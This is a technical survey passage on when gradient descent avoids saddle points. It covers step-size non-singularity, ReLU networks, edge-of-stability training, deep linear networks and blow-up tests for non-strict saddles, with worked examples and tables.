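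One step multiplies a small displacement at w by the matrix I − ηH(w), where H(w) is the Hessian. If G has continuous first derivatives, it is non-singular exactly when this matrix is invertible at almost every w. For each w, the determinant of I − ηH(w) is a polynomial in η of degree at most n that equals 1 at η = 0, so at most n step sizes make it zero.

Musat and Boumal use this to prove a result about fixed step sizes. For each w, the determinant is zero for only finitely many η, so by Fubini's theorem the set of pairs (w, η) where it is zero has measure zero. By the same theorem, for almost every η, the set of w where the determinant is zero also has measure zero. G is therefore non-singular for almost every η. The argument needs only continuous second derivatives.

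A counting argument shows the slightly stronger result that at most countably many step sizes are bad. In a box of volume V, each point lies in the singular sets of at most n step sizes, so the volumes of all these sets add up to at most nV, and only countably many of them can be positive. Adding a small random number to η avoids the bad step sizes with probability one.

Large steps also cause difficulties near the saddle. The earlier proofs use a version of the stable manifold theorem that requires I − ηH to be invertible at the saddle, where H is the Hessian. This condition fails for (ab − 1)² when η = 1/2. The saddle is the origin, where H has eigenvalues 2 and −2, so the eigenvalues of I − ηH, called multipliers, are 0 and 2. Musat and Boumal use a more general version from 1977 that allows a multiplier of zero. As long as one multiplier exceeds 1, the iterates that stay near the saddle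 lie in a set of measure zero. This also removes a condition from an earlier theorem by Schaeffer and McCalla, which allowed steps up to 2/ℓ but assumed that 1/η is not an eigenvalue of the Hessian at any saddle.

For (ab − 1)² no step size is bad. The determinant is

(1 − 2ηa²)(1 − 2ηb²) − 4η²(2ab − 1)²,

which contains the term −12η²a²b² and so is never identically zero for η > 0. Gradient descent therefore avoids the saddle for almost every start, whatever the step size. Some starts do lead to it. On the line b = −a, one step multiplies a by 1 − 2η(1 + a²), so for η < 1 every start on this line with a² < 1/η − 1 converges to the origin. With η = 0.1 these starts form the segment |a| < 3.

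### Networks with kinks

A ReLU loss has no Hessian where a neuron switches on or off, so the determinant argument works only in the regions between these boundaries. In a deep network, it is not obvious that the boundaries have measure zero. For example, if the output is max(0, θ₂ max(0, θ₁)) and θ₁ is negative, the inner ReLU outputs 0, so the outer ReLU's input is 0, where it has its kink, for every θ₂.

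The kink is harmless here because the output is zero throughout that half-plane. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar show that the same thing happens in general for networks with *piecewise analytic* activations. These are analytic between isolated break points and include ReLU, leaky ReLU and the sigmoid. The proof goes through the layers one at a time and distinguishes three cases for the previous layer's output on a given input.

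- If it is not zero, changing the next weight matrix moves the next layer's input in every direction. Only a measure-zero set of weights puts that input on a kink.
- If it is zero and remains zero when the earlier weights change slightly, the next layer's output is locally constant and has no kink.
- The remaining weights lie on the boundary of the region where the output is zero, or at a kink of an earlier layer. By induction, both sets have measure zero.

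The loss is therefore analytic outside a set of measure zero. Inside each analytic region, det(I − ηH), where η is the step size and H is the Hessian, is an analytic function of the weights, so it is zero either everywhere in the region or only on a set of measure zero. So a step size is bad only if 1/η is an eigenvalue of H throughout some region.

For ReLU networks, some step sizes make gradient descent map a region of positive volume onto a surface. Suppose the output includes a trainable constant c and every neuron outputs zero on all the data. The mean squared error then depends only on c, with second derivative 2, so a step with η = 1/2 sends c to the average label from any starting value.

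Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar conclude that G is non-singular for almost every step size, for any fixed data and any analytic loss function. The network may combine fully connected, convolutional and softmax attention layers, though the proof assumes generic data for convolutional layers, where several weights must stay equal. The result also covers stochastic gradient descent, because each batch is a dataset. It extends to schedules that change the step size, because composing non-singular maps gives a non-singular map. The question remains open for recurrent networks, which use the same weights at every time step, because the weights that satisfy these equalities could all lie where the larger network has kinks.

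### What non-singularity leaves out

A non-singular map almost never reaches a given measure-zero set in finitely many steps. Gradient descent usually approaches a saddle without ever landing on it, and non-singularity alone does not exclude this. For x² + y³, the map is

G(x, y) = ((1 − 2η)x, y − 3ηy²),

whose Jacobian determinant, (1 − 2η)(1 − 6ηy), vanishes only on the line y = 1/(6η) unless η = 1/2. The map is non-singular for every other step size, yet for η < 1/2 gradient descent converges to the saddle from a whole region of starts.

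Ruling out convergence to a saddle also requires the local result from the standard proof, which needs a direction of expansion and a map that is differentiable at the saddle. ReLU networks can have saddles at points where the second derivatives do not exist. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar mention a further requirement, that the set of saddles has measure zero, which takes more care to establish when the network has more weights than data points. This condition is not sufficient either, since the example x² + y³ has only one saddle.

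### The critical points when the target is a straight line

Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek (2022), in *Gradient descent provably escapes saddle points*, supply the local result for one class of ReLU networks. The network has one input x, N hidden neurons and the output

Φ(x) = c + Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼx + bⱼ),

with 3N + 1 trainable numbers. The target f is an *affine* function, meaning a straight line, with slope s ≠ 0. The loss is the integral of (Φ(x) − f(x))² over an interval [α, β], which equals β − α times the population loss for uniformly distributed inputs.

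The proof depends on the complete list of critical points from *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek, 2021). Besides the global minima, where the loss is zero, the list contains points where the network outputs a constant and points where its graph zigzags around the target. The constant is always the target's value at the midpoint of the interval.

A zigzag has an even number n of evenly spaced breakpoints, which divide the interval into n + 1 equal pieces. On each piece the error Φ − f is a straight line that crosses zero in the middle, with slope alternating between −s/(n + 1) and s/(n + 1). Integrating the squared error gives

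L = s²(β − α)³/(12(n + 1)⁴),

and n = 0 gives the loss of the constant output. For s = 1 on [0, 1] the first levels are as follows.

| n | Breakpoints | Slopes of the network | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 |
| 2 | 1/3, 2/3 | 2/3, 4/3, 2/3 | 1/972 ≈ 0.0010 |
| 4 | 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 | 4/5, 6/5, 4/5, 6/5, 4/5 | 1/7500 ≈ 0.00013 |

The case n = 2 needs only two neurons:

Φ(x) = 1/2 + (2/3) max(0, x − 1/3) − (2/3) max(0, 2/3 − x).

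At a critical point, the error and the error multiplied by x must both average to zero over the part of the interval where a neuron is active. Here each neuron is active on pairs of neighbouring pieces. The error averages to zero on each piece, and the error multiplied by x cancels within each pair because the error has opposite slopes on the two pieces. This cancellation requires every neuron to cover an even number of pieces, so n must be even and the neurons must alternate in direction. The neuron that breaks at the first point is active to the right, the one that breaks at the second point is active to the left, and so on.

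All critical points with zigzag output are saddles. A critical point with constant output can be either a saddle or a local minimum, depending on whether a small parameter change can lower the loss by activating a neuron.

### The proof for shallow ReLU networks

Cheridito and colleagues had to solve two problems near the saddles. The first is that the Hessian's eigenvalues can be arbitrarily large. Multiplying a neuron's wⱼ and bⱼ by a positive number t and dividing vⱼ by t leaves the output unchanged, so each zigzag belongs to an unbounded family of saddles. The second derivative with respect to vⱼ grows like t², so the largest eigenvalue takes every sufficiently large value along the family. Every sufficiently small step size η therefore equals 1/μ for some eigenvalue μ of the Hessian H at one of these saddles, and I − ηH is not invertible there.

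They prove a version of the stable manifold theorem that allows this. Iterates that remain close to a saddle lie on the graph of a Lipschitz function from the span of the non-expanding directions to the span of the expanding ones. The graph may have corners, unlike the smooth surface in the classical theorem, but it still has measure zero. Its preimages under G also have measure zero if the Jacobian of G is invertible almost everywhere, and a determinant argument shows that this holds for almost every step size.

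The second problem concerns neurons on the edge of switching off. Take a neuron with w > 0 and breakpoint t = −b/w. If t lies inside the interval, the derivative of the loss with respect to b is

2v ∫ₜ^β (Φ(x) − f(x)) dx.

Once t passes β, the neuron outputs zero on the whole interval and the derivative is zero. The gradient has a kink at t = β, so the Hessian does not exist there. Cheridito and colleagues remove the kink by replacing the gradient with one that uses the integral formula on both sides of β.

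The modified gradient is wrong for switched-off neurons, but this does not affect the argument. A switched-off neuron has zero gradient, so gradient descent never moves it again. If the iterates converge to a point where a neuron is exactly on the edge, that neuron cannot be off at any late step, because it would have stayed where it was, away from the edge. The true and modified gradients therefore agree from some step onwards, and gradient descent follows the smooth modified map.

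At a constant-output saddle, the derivative of the modified gradient with respect to b is −s(β − α)v/w for a neuron on the edge. It is negative when svw > 0, meaning activating the neuron would bring the output closer to the target. The negative derivative provides the expanding direction. At the zigzags, Cheridito and colleagues instead find a negative eigenvalue of the ordinary Hessian.

They prove that, for almost every step size, the starting points from which gradient descent converges to a saddle in a set S have measure zero. S excludes two kinds of saddle. In the first, some neuron has w = b = 0, and the loss may not have a gradient there. In the second, the output is constant, every neuron is either off or an edge neuron, and none has svw > 0. At least one edge neuron then has v = 0, so the derivative above is zero and gives no direction of expansion.

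### A threshold on the limiting loss

Because the critical loss levels are known, the limiting loss reveals what kind of point a run has converged to. For even N, Cheridito and colleagues prove that if gradient descent converges and its limiting loss is below

s²(β − α)³/(12(N − 1)⁴),

then this loss is zero, for almost every step size and almost every such start.

With N = 4, s = 1 and the interval [0, 1], the threshold is 1/972. The only positive level below it is 1/7500. Saddles at that level have four different breakpoints, so they use all four neurons, and no neuron can have w = b = 0. These saddles therefore belong to S, and gradient descent almost surely avoids them. The argument does not extend to the level 1/972 itself, because two neurons are enough to form the zigzag at that level and the other two might end at w = b = 0, where the theorem does not apply.

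For N = 2, the threshold is 1/12, the loss of the best constant, so almost every convergent run that does better than that constant fits the target exactly. For N = 10, the threshold is only 1/78,732. The condition therefore comes close to assuming the conclusion for wide networks, even though they can fit a straight line as easily as narrow ones.

The theorem also assumes that gradient descent converges. The finite-length argument from the previous section doesn't prove this here, because it requires the path to be bounded and the loss to decrease along it. Nothing in this setting guarantees a bounded path, and the loss may not decrease when the steps are large.

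### Inactive neurons trap some starts

A neuron is *inactive* if it outputs zero on the whole interval and still does so after any sufficiently small change in its weights. In the 2021 classification, a point is a non-global local minimum exactly when c equals the midpoint value of f and each neuron is either inactive or on the edge with svw < 0. Theorems about saddles don't rule out convergence to these minima, and gradient descent reaches them from a set of starting points with positive measure. If all neurons start inactive, only c changes during training. On [0, 1], c then converges to the midpoint value for every η < 1, and the loss stays at or above s²/12.

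A neuron is inactive throughout [0, 1] if b < 0 and w + b < 0. If w and b are initialised as independent standard normal numbers, a common choice, the direction of (w, b) is uniformly random. The inactive directions span 135° of the 360°, so each neuron starts inactive with probability 3/8.

| Neurons N | All start inactive | At least one starts inactive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 61% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 85% |
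| 10 | 0.005% | 99% |

Extra width thus makes a complete failure rare, and one active neuron is enough to fit an affine target perfectly, but other targets need every neuron. Jentzen and Riekert (2024), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, study networks with one hidden layer and targets that no such network can match exactly, such as a smooth curve. They prove that weights with a loss close enough to the minimum have no inactive neurons, since using an inactive neuron could always improve the fit. Neurons that start inactive stay inactive, and wider networks are more likely to start with at least one, so the probability of missing the global minimum tends to 1 as the width grows. The result covers stochastic gradient descent, Adam and several other methods.

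Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2024) extend this to deep ReLU networks and finite datasets with distinct inputs in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*. They assume that, with probability approaching 1, the network cannot fit the data exactly. The probability of missing the global minimum then approaches 1 at least exponentially fast as the first hidden layer gets wider or the network gets deeper. Both papers point out that training may still reach local minima whose loss is close to the lowest possible value, so these theorems do not show that training fails in practice. The theorems also do not apply to networks with enough weights to fit all their data, which is the usual setting for proofs of global convergence.

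A very deep but narrow network can still be likely to start entirely inactive. *Non-convergence of stochastic gradient descent in the training of deep neural networks* (2020) estimates this probability and shows that repeated random starts help only if their number grows fast enough with the size of the network.

Neurons can also become inactive during training, depending on the step size. *Convergence to good non-optimal critical points in the training of neural networks* (2022) proves, for a simplified ReLU network, that gradient flow cannot deactivate an active neuron in finite time, although gradient descent can do so in one step. For the one-weight loss (max(0, w) − 1)² with η = 0.8, the minimum at w = 1 attracts nearby iterates, but one step from w = 3 leads to −0.2, where the gradient is zero. Every start above 8/3 reaches this flat region in one step, and every negative start is already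 in it.

For affine targets, switching to leaky ReLU removes the trap. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small positive constant instead of setting them to zero, so a neuron that receives only negative inputs still has a nonzero output. Cheridito and colleagues prove that, with leaky ReLU and an affine target, every critical point is either a global minimum or a saddle.

### Choosing the step size during training

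If no single step size is safe everywhere, one can choose it anew at each step. A *backtracking line search* starts with a trial step η̄ and multiplies it by a factor τ < 1 until the loss falls enough:

L(w) − L(w − η∇L(w)) ≥ rη‖∇L(w)‖², with 0 < r < 1.

Gradient descent on x⁴ with η = 0.01 diverges when started at x = 8. From the same point, a line search with η̄ = 0.01, τ = 1/2 and r = 0.1 rejects the step size 0.01, accepts 0.005, and moves to x = −2.24.

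The line search complicates the proof of saddle avoidance. A tiny change in w can change which trial step size passes the test, so the update is a discontinuous function of w. Each step applies one of a list of smooth maps, one for each step size η̄, τη̄, τ²η̄ and so on. But the choice of map depends on the current weights, and the stable manifold theorem is about repeated use of a single map.

Musat and Boumal modify the method so that when the gradient norm falls below a chosen threshold, the next search starts from the last accepted step size instead of η̄. If the iterates converge to a saddle, the accepted step sizes eventually stop increasing. They cannot shrink indefinitely, because the gradient is Lipschitz near the saddle and every sufficiently short step passes the test. Only finitely many values remain possible, so the step size eventually becomes constant and the method becomes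 ordinary gradient descent.

The earlier steps could have used any maps from the list, but the list is countable, and for almost every η̄ all of its maps are non-singular. So the exceptional starts again form a countable union of measure-zero sets. Musat and Boumal conclude that, for every loss with continuous second derivatives and almost every η̄, the method avoids strict saddles from almost every start.

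The line search also helps with premise 4. If the loss is analytic, the iterates from every start either converge or leave every bounded set. For almost every η̄ and almost every start, any limit is a critical point whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. This limit may still be a non-strict saddle. On x³, for example, the method converges to the saddle at 0 from every start between 0 and 1 − r when η̄ ≤ 1/3. The theorem does not cover ReLU losses because it requires second derivatives.

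### Training at the stability limit

Step sizes above 1/ℓ are common in practice. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) describes a pattern that Cohen and colleagues documented in 2021 across many architectures, datasets and loss functions. When gradient descent uses all the data at each step, the largest Hessian eigenvalue, or *sharpness*, rises early in training until it reaches about 2/η. It then oscillates in a narrow band around that value while the loss continues to fall, though not at every step. In one of the paper's own runs, a three-layer network learns to classify small colour images from CIFAR-10 with η = 0.5, so 2/η is 4.

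*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) explains that at this *edge of stability*, the multiplier along the sharpest direction is close to −1, so the iterates jump from side to side. The paper attributes the continued stability to a mechanism that Damian and colleagues described, in which the oscillation pushes the weights towards regions with lower sharpness.

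The loss (ab − 1)² shows a cruder form of the same effect. With step size η = 0.1, a minimum attracts nearby iterates only if its sharpness, 2(a² + b²), is below 2/η = 20. The start (4, 0.1) is close to the minimum (4, 0.25), but the sharpness there is about 32, which is too high.

| Step | a | b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 4.01 | 0.58 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 3.86 | −0.48 | 8.24 |
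| 3 | 3.58 | 1.73 | 26.97 |
| 4 | 1.78 | −1.99 | 20.65 |
| 5 | −0.02 | −0.37 | 0.98 |

The jumps in b grow until they carry the weights out of the steep valley. Gradient descent then converges to a minimum near (−1, −1), where the sharpness is about 4. The loss rises 75-fold along the way, so no argument that relies on a falling loss applies to this run.

Other training methods have their own limits on sharpness. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that under stochastic gradient descent the sharpness settles below 2/η, and that it settles lower with smaller batches. The curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches, does reach 2/η. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes how momentum and rescaling individual weights change the threshold. *The Road Taken* (2026) compares gradient descent, Adam, AdaGrad and two other methods on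 CIFAR-10 and finds systematic deviations from the predicted thresholds, which depend on the method.

These observations show that such runs violate the condition η < 1/ℓ, even if ℓ refers only to the weights that training visits. The results for almost every step size still apply, because they do not require the loss to fall. However, they do not guarantee that the iterates converge, and at large steps the iterates may not. On (ab − 1)² with η = 0.6, every minimum is too sharp to attract nearby iterates, and gradient descent can settle into a stable cycle between about (0.73, 0.73) and (1.14, 1.14). Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar find similar cycles in a two-layer ReLU network with one weight per layer, and longer cycles appear as the step size grows.

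## Saddle points with no direction of negative curvature

Premise 3 requires the Hessian to have a negative eigenvalue at every saddle, because the standard proof needs a direction in which gradient descent moves away from the saddle. If a saddle has no negative eigenvalue, gradient descent may converge to it from a large set of starting points or from almost none, and the Hessian at the saddle does not determine which.

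### One Hessian, three outcomes

Gradient flow on x²/2 + y³/3 satisfies dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = −y². From a start with y₀ > 0,

y(t) = y₀/(1 + y₀t),

so every start with y > 0 flows to the saddle at the origin. It does so slowly: from y₀ = 1, y is still 0.01 at t = 99. Ubl, Hale and Yazdani (2023), in *Linear Regularizers Enforce the Strict Saddle Property*, use this function, with the variables swapped, to show that premise 3 cannot simply be dropped. Gradient descent with a step size η < 2 behaves in the same way from every start with 0 < y ≤ 1/η. From a larger y, it overshoots to a negative value and runs away.

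Changing the higher-order term changes the outcome but leaves the Hessian at diag(1, 0).

| Function | Origin | Starts that flow to the origin |
|---|---|---|
| x²/2 + y⁴/4 | minimum | all |
| x²/2 + y³/3 | saddle | y ≥ 0, half the plane |
| x²/2 − y⁴/4 | saddle | y = 0, a line |

A proof therefore has to examine the higher-order terms, which is hard for arbitrary functions. Lee and colleagues' example was the quartic Σ qᵢⱼxᵢ²xⱼ². Substituting sᵢ = xᵢ² shows that the origin is a local minimum exactly when Σ qᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ ≥ 0 for all s with no negative entries. Checking each coordinate separately is not enough, because x⁴ − 4x²y² + y⁴ rises along both axes but equals −2t⁴ on the diagonal x = y = t. A single direction of descent proves that the origin is not a minimum, but there is in general no short proof that it is one unless NP = co-NP.

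This hardness result concerns arbitrary polynomials. The losses of neural networks have more structure, and networks without activation functions are the best-studied case.

### Deep linear networks

A *deep linear network* multiplies its input by N weight matrices in turn, so its output is W_N···W₁x. It can represent only linear functions, but its loss is not convex in the weights. With one neuron per layer and the single data point x = 1, y = 1, half the squared error is

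L = ½(w₁w₂···w_N − 1)² = ½ − w₁w₂···w_N + ½(w₁w₂···w_N)².

In the Taylor expansion of the loss at the origin, the first non-constant term has degree N, the number of layers. With two layers, the Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the origin is a strict saddle. With three or more layers, the Hessian is zero there, but the origin is still a saddle because the product of the weights takes both signs nearby.

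For three weights x, y and z, the gradient of ½(xyz − 1)² is (xyz − 1)(yz, xz, xy). It is zero at the global minima, where xyz = 1, and on the three coordinate axes, where at least two weights are zero. Near a point (0, 0, c) with c ≠ 0, the loss is ½ − cxy to second order, so the Hessian at that point has eigenvalues c, −c and 0, and the point is a strict saddle. The same holds on the other two axes, so the origin is the only non-strict saddle.

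*Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) recounts Kawaguchi's 2016 result that every local minimum of a deep linear network's squared loss is global and every other critical point is a saddle. Premise 5 therefore holds at every depth, but premise 3 fails with two or more hidden layers. Non-strict saddles also occur in other networks, including the convolutional network of Brutzkus and Globerson and the two-neuron ReLU network in *When Both Layers Learn* (2026).

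### Strict and non-strict saddles of matrix products

Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2025), in *The Loss Landscape of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, classify all critical points of these losses as global minima, strict saddles or non-strict saddles. A saddle is non-strict if the product W_N···W₁ has rank r and is the best rank-r fit to the data, and three of the weight matrices also have rank r.

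For example, take three layers of 2 × 2 matrices and the loss ½‖W₃W₂W₁ − M‖², where M = diag(2, 1).

- If every Wⱼ is diag(2^(1/3), 0), the product is diag(2, 0) and the loss is 1/2. This is the best rank-one fit to M, so the saddle is non-strict.
- If every Wⱼ is diag(0, 1), the product is diag(0, 1) and the loss is 2. This is a rank-one fit but not the best one. Adding ε to the top-right entry of W₃ and to the bottom-left entry of W₁ lowers the loss to 2 − ε² + ε⁴/2, so the saddle is strict.

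The non-strict saddle thus corresponds to a network that has learned the larger part of the target and nothing of the smaller part.

When a two-layer network has learned diag(2, 0), adding ε to the bottom-right entry of both matrices adds ε² to the missing entry of the product and lowers the loss by about ε². With a third matrix that has a zero in that position, the same change leaves the product unchanged, and adding ε to all three bottom-right entries lowers the loss only at order ε³.

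### Convergence for two layers and for more

Bah and colleagues proved the main results on gradient flow for these networks. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks* (Nguegnang, Rauhut and Terstiege, 2021) summarises those results and extends them to gradient descent. Both papers assume that the training inputs span the whole input space.

Under this assumption, gradient flow stays bounded and converges to a critical point from every starting point. For almost every starting point, the product of the weight matrices converges to the best fit among all matrices of some rank k. With two layers, k is the largest rank that the network and the data allow, so the limit is a global minimum. With three or more layers, the theorem does not determine k.

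The uncertainty about k comes from premise 3. The proof uses the theorem on strict saddles. In the example with M = diag(2, 1), that theorem rules out diag(0, 1) as a limit but not diag(2, 0) or the zero matrix, because some saddles with these products are non-strict. Bah and colleagues conjecture that k is always the largest possible rank.

The boundedness proof relies on a conserved quantity. Along gradient flow, the differences

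Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ − WⱼWⱼᵀ

remain constant for neighbouring layers. Gradient descent changes them. For ½(ab − 1)², each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)². Nguegnang and colleagues prove by induction that the differences stay bounded if the step sizes meet certain conditions. The weights then stay bounded too, and the Łojasiewicz inequality gives convergence to a critical point. The rest of the result carries over: a global minimum for almost every start with two layers, and a best fit of some rank with more. The step size may vary during training, and the largest permitted value does not shrink exponentially with depth.

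### What the conserved differences rule out

For networks with one neuron per layer, gradient flow avoids saddles from almost every starting point at any depth, and the proof doesn't use the Hessian. Gradient flow on ½(w₁···w_N − 1)² keeps each wᵢ² − wⱼ² constant. At every saddle, at least two weights wᵢ and wⱼ are zero, so wᵢ² − wⱼ² = 0. A path that converges to the saddle must therefore start with |wᵢ| = |wⱼ|. The points where this holds for some i ≠ j form a finite union of hyperplanes, which has measure zero.

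The path also stays bounded, for the same reason as on (ab − 1)². Gradient flow therefore converges to a global minimum from almost every start. For three weights, it converges to the origin only from the origin itself and from the four half-lines where |x| = |y| = |z| and xyz < 0.

The same argument still excludes the origin when the layers are wider. All the differences are zero there, so a path can reach it only from a *balanced* start, where Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ = WⱼWⱼᵀ for all neighbouring layers, and balanced starts have measure zero. But at saddles where the network has learned part of the target, the differences can take a range of values, so they do not restrict the start in the same way.

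Balanced starts still matter because very small initial weights are nearly balanced. *On Non-local Convergence Analysis of Deep Linear Networks* covers any balanced start for networks where at least one layer has a single neuron. It identifies the limit of every gradient-flow path, including those that end at a saddle. On paths to a global minimum, the convergence rate ranges from polynomial to geometric, depending on the stage.

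### Slow escape

Avoiding the saddle does not make training fast. Suppose all N weights start at the same small positive value s₀. They stay equal, and their common value s satisfies

ds/dt = sᴺ⁻¹(1 − sᴺ).

For N = 2, s grows geometrically at first, so the escape time depends only on log(1/s₀). For N ≥ 3, the escape time is about 1/((N − 2)s₀ᴺ⁻²). The table gives the time to reach s = 1/2.

| Layers N | From s₀ = 0.1 | From s₀ = 0.01 |
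|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 98 |
| 4 | 48 | 4,998 |
| 5 | 331 | 333,331 |

A larger random start does not remove the problem in a narrow network. If the N weights are independent standard normal numbers, the average of log|w| is about −0.635, so their product typically has size e^(−0.635N), or about 3 × 10⁻⁶ for N = 20. The derivative with respect to each weight is proportional to the product of the others, so it is usually tiny too. Shamir found that the training time of narrow linear networks can grow exponentially with depth.

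Wider networks can pass several saddles in succession. Wendin and Altafini describe training that starts near the origin as a series of nearly flat stretches, with the loss dropping sharply each time the network learns another singular value of the data, beginning with the largest. When training starts further from the origin, the network learns all the singular values at once, and faster.

In the three-layer example with M = diag(2, 1), if every weight matrix starts at diag(0.01, 0.01), the matrices stay diagonal and their two diagonal entries evolve separately. The first takes about 50 units of time to become large and the second about 100. The loss therefore stays near 2.5 until about t = 50, falls to about 0.5, and remains there until nearly t = 100. On this second plateau, the weights are close to the non-strict saddle with product diag(2, 0). A stopping rule based on a small gradient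 could end training there.

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) applies a similar reduction to networks with activation functions. Near the saddle, each layer's gradient has approximately rank one, and a single number measuring the overlap between the layers determines its direction. This reduces the high-dimensional gradient flow to two coupled scalar inequalities, which can be integrated to get the escape time.

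### Weakly strict saddles

Most losses lack the conserved differences that linear networks have. In *Avoidance of Non-Strict Saddle Points by Blow-Up*, Achour and colleagues develop a test that uses only the Taylor expansion at the saddle. Let w* be a critical point of a smooth loss L.

1. Find the lowest order k ≥ 2 at which some partial derivative of L is non-zero at w*. Let p be the sum of all terms of that order in the Taylor expansion. It is a homogeneous polynomial, meaning that p(ru) = rᵏp(u).
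2. Restrict p to the unit sphere and call the result P. For a unit vector u, P(u) describes how the loss changes in that direction: L(w* + ru) ≈ L(w*) + rᵏP(u).
3. Find the critical points of P on the sphere.

The saddle is *weakly strict* if, at every critical point z of P, either P(z) < 0 or the Hessian of P on the sphere has a negative eigenvalue. It is *tamed* if the critical points of P are isolated.

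For k = 2, weakly strict means the same as strict. Here P(u) = ½uᵀHu, where H is the Hessian of L, and the critical points of P on the unit sphere are the unit eigenvectors of H. At an eigenvector that does not belong to the smallest eigenvalue, P decreases towards an eigenvector that does, so the Hessian of P on the sphere has a negative eigenvalue. At an eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue, the condition requires P < 0, so this eigenvalue is negative.

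Tameness is a separate restriction that some ordinary strict saddles do not satisfy. The standard theorem covers the saddle of x² + y² − z² at the origin, but this saddle is not tame because the critical points of P include every unit vector in the xy-plane and so are not isolated.

### The blow-up step by step

The proof turns each critical point of P into something that behaves like a strict saddle. Write w = w* + ru, where r is the distance from the saddle and the unit vector u is the direction. Gradient flow then becomes

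dr/dt = −krᵏ⁻¹P(u) + …, du/dt = −rᵏ⁻² grad P(u) + …,

where grad P is the gradient on the sphere and the dots stand for terms of higher order in r. For k ≥ 3, both speeds have a factor rᵏ⁻², which tends to zero at the saddle. This factor causes the slow escape and hides the direction of motion from the Hessian.

Dividing both equations by rᵏ⁻² changes the speed along each path but not its shape. With the new time variable τ,

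dr/dτ = −krP(u) + …, du/dτ = −grad P(u) + ….

These equations are also defined at r = 0, where a sphere of directions replaces the single point w*. This is why the method is called a *blow-up*. On this sphere, u follows the gradient flow of P and converges to a critical point of P.

At a rest point z, the linear approximation has growth rate −kP(z) in the radial direction, and its growth rates along the sphere are the negatives of the eigenvalues of the Hessian of P. If P(z) < 0, paths near z move away from the saddle. If the Hessian of P has a negative eigenvalue, nearby paths turn away from the direction z. A weakly strict saddle therefore has at least one positive growth rate at every rest point.

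The stable manifold theorem now applies at each rest point and shows that paths staying near it start in a set of measure zero. The sphere is closed and bounded, so a tamed saddle has finitely many rest points. Achour and colleagues prove that if a path stays close enough to the saddle, its direction eventually stays close to one of these rest points. The paths that stay near the saddle therefore start in a set of measure zero.

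Taking preimages then extends the result to distant starting points, as in the standard proof. This step needs no bound on a step size, because the time-one map of the flow is invertible where it is defined.

### Testing the examples

For the loss ½(xyz − 1)², the lowest-order nonconstant term at the origin is p = −xyz, which has degree k = 3. Restricted to the unit sphere, p has 14 critical points.

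| Direction | Number | P | Positive growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| along a coordinate axis | 6 | 0 | 1, along the sphere |
| (±1, ±1, ±1)/√3 with positive product | 4 | −0.192 | 0.577, outwards |
| (±1, ±1, ±1)/√3 with negative product | 4 | 0.192 | 1.155, along the sphere |

Each has a positive growth rate, so the saddle is weakly strict, and it is tamed because there are only 14 critical points. In the last row, the radial growth rate is −0.577, so a path that starts exactly in one of these four directions converges to the saddle. These directions are the four half-lines found from the conserved differences.

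For x²/2 + y³/3, the lowest-order term is p = x²/2, so k = 2. In the directions (0, 1) and (0, −1), P is zero and its second derivative along the unit circle is 1, so the saddle is not weakly strict. This is the correct classification, because paths from a set of starting points with positive measure converge to the saddle. However, x²/2 − y⁴/4 has the same p, so its saddle is not weakly strict either, although almost every path avoids it.

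The test fails in this way whenever the Hessian is non-zero and has no negative eigenvalue. Achour and colleagues point to the Gromoll–Meyer splitting lemma, which changes coordinates to separate the flat directions from the curved ones. In the two examples the variables are already separate, so only the y term needs testing. The unit sphere in one dimension consists of the points 1 and −1 and has no tangent directions, so the condition requires P < 0 at both points. It holds for −y⁴/4, where P = −1/4 at both, and fails for y³/3, where P(1) = 1/3.

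### The measure-zero theorem and its limits

Achour and colleagues prove that, for any set of tamed weakly strict saddles of a smooth loss, gradient flow converges to one of them from only a measure-zero set of starting points. The result holds even if there are uncountably many saddles, by the same covering argument that Panageas and Piliouras used.

For analytic losses they prove a stronger version. If a bounded connected component of the set of critical points consists only of tamed weakly strict saddles, then almost no path even comes arbitrarily close to it. The proof relies on the Łojasiewicz inequality, which implies that a path that did so would have to converge to one of the saddles.

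Achour and colleagues also state that the origin of a deep linear network is a weakly strict saddle. That is true for the three weights above but not for four. With p = −w₁w₂w₃w₄, the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) is a critical point of P where both P and its Hessian are zero. Near that direction, P behaves like −w₂w₃w₄, the polynomial from the three-weight case. For inconclusive cases, Achour and colleagues suggest repeating the blow-up to get a finer test.

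Tameness fails at the origin whenever a hidden layer has two or more neurons. Rotating that layer's outputs and undoing the rotation in the next layer leaves p unchanged, so the critical points of P form continuous families. Achour and colleagues conjecture that the theorem holds without tameness, which appears to be still open. A proof would not cover the four-weight case, where the saddle is not weakly strict. For gradient flow, the conserved differences already exclude the origin at every depth and width, so the conjecture matters more for other saddles and other losses.

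The theorem does not cover gradient descent with a fixed step size or losses with kinks. It also does not cover the loss of Brutzkus and Globerson, because that loss behaves like x² − |y|³ near the saddle and its third derivative jumps there.

### Adding a linear term

Another approach is to change the loss so that its saddles become strict or disappear. Ubl and colleagues add a linear term ⟨l, w⟩ with a fixed vector l. This leaves the Hessian unchanged at every point but moves the critical points. By a theorem of Milnor, for almost every l, the Hessian of the new function is invertible at all its critical points, so all its saddles are strict.

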